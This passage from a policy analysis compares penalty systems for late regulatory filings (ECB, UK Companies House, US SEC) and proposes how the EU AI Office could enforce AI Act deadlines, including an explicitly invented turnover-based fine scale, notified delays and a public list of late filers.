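The ECB's fine for a 46-hour delay was nearly 17 times its penalty for a 65-day delay. The ratio is not a rule for setting fines, because the ECB used different powers in the two cases and found the 46-hour breach deliberate. But it reflects a sensible distinction that the British scale has no way to include. An emergency report loses much of its value within hours, while an assessment of long-term risks may be nearly as useful two months later.

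### What could transfer to AI models

A fixed scale of penalties would suit the public summary of training content best. The summary is due when the model goes on the EU market, so officials can usually establish the delay from public information. The Commission could publish indicative amounts, but it could not apply them automatically, because Article 101 requires it to consider the gravity of each breach and to hear the provider first.

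Penalties of £150 would mean nothing to an AI developer, so the scale would have to depend on turnover. The following example is invented, but it keeps the steps and proportions of the British scale:

| Delay | Share of turnover | Turnover of €400 million | Turnover of €50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 month | 0.01% | €40,000 | €5 million |
| Over 1 month, up to 3 months | 0.025% | €100,000 | €12.5 million |
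| Over 3 months, up to 6 months | 0.05% | €200,000 | €25 million |
| Over 6 months | 0.1% | €400,000 | €50 million |

The smaller company in the earlier example saved €300,000 by publishing its summary a year late. Under this scale it would lose €100,000 overall, provided the Commission fined it every time. To keep companies from treating the fines as a price for publishing late, the Commission should make clear that these amounts apply only to careless delays and that deliberate delays will bring larger fines. It should also treat a summary with empty mandatory fields as missing, as Companies House does with unsigned accounts.

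The German experience suggests that reliable checking matters more than the exact size of the fines. AIAL's index already lists 46 models without a summary. The AI Office could check each entry, write to the providers and give them six weeks to publish the summary or show that it is not yet due. This would take little technical expertise.

The code of practice already allows a limited form of **notified delay**, since signatories can send a model report late if they supply an interim report. The Commission could do something similar for training summaries. It cannot waive a legal duty, but it could announce that it will not seek a fine if the provider gives notice by the release date, explains the delay and publishes within 15 days. If Google had published a short notice when it released Gemini 3 without a summary, rights holders would have known whether to expect one soon.

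The American cases suggest that, in such a system, the notice should disclose any known problem that could change the content of the document, and officials should later compare the stated reason for the delay with what the provider announces. The Commission could also borrow the idea behind Form S-3 and offer the extension only to providers that have met all their deadlines in the previous 12 months, which would give punctual companies a reason to stay punctual.

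None of this should apply to serious incidents. A provider rarely needs extra time to report one, because it can send an incomplete initial report and add the details later. Abanca's case also shows how waiting for a report can hinder a supervisor.

A **public list of late filers** would be the cheapest of the three measures. The AI Office could keep one better than AIAL, because it can ask a provider whether a release legally counts as an older model with a deadline in 2027. It should let the provider comment before adding a model, since a wrong entry could lose the company customers. The list would work only for documents that providers must publish.

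### Where the comparison with accounts breaks down

Anyone who knows when a company's financial year ends can work out when its accounts are due. But several deadlines for AI models start from something only the provider knows, such as the day it could foresee that a training run would pass the compute threshold, or the day it first suspected that its model was involved in an attack. A fixed penalty scale would therefore give the provider a reason to claim a later starting date. Officials would have to investigate that date before they could calculate the penalty, which would remove much of the advantage of an automatic system.

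Accounts also follow detailed standards, and outside auditors check those of larger companies. The eight American cases show that audited companies still make mistakes, but the auditor at least gives the regulator a second source. Nobody has to audit a provider's technical file. If the Commission punished only lateness, a provider could send a thin or inaccurate file on time, so officials would have to check the content as well.

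The American system depends heavily on investors who notice a missing report and sell their shares. A model's customers are less likely to react, because they cannot see whether the provider has a technical file or has sent the AI Office its model report. They can see when a training summary is missing, but they learn little from that about whether the model will work well in their product. Customers who have built on a model may also find it expensive to switch, whereas investors can usually sell shares in seconds.

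Most British private companies have no stock market investors, so Companies House has to rely on penalties and prosecutions. The AI Office is in a similar position but deals with far fewer companies. Companies House could not examine the reasons for 300,000 late filings a year, but the AI Office sent its first round of questions to a few dozen providers, so it can ask each late provider what happened and whether the delay did any harm.
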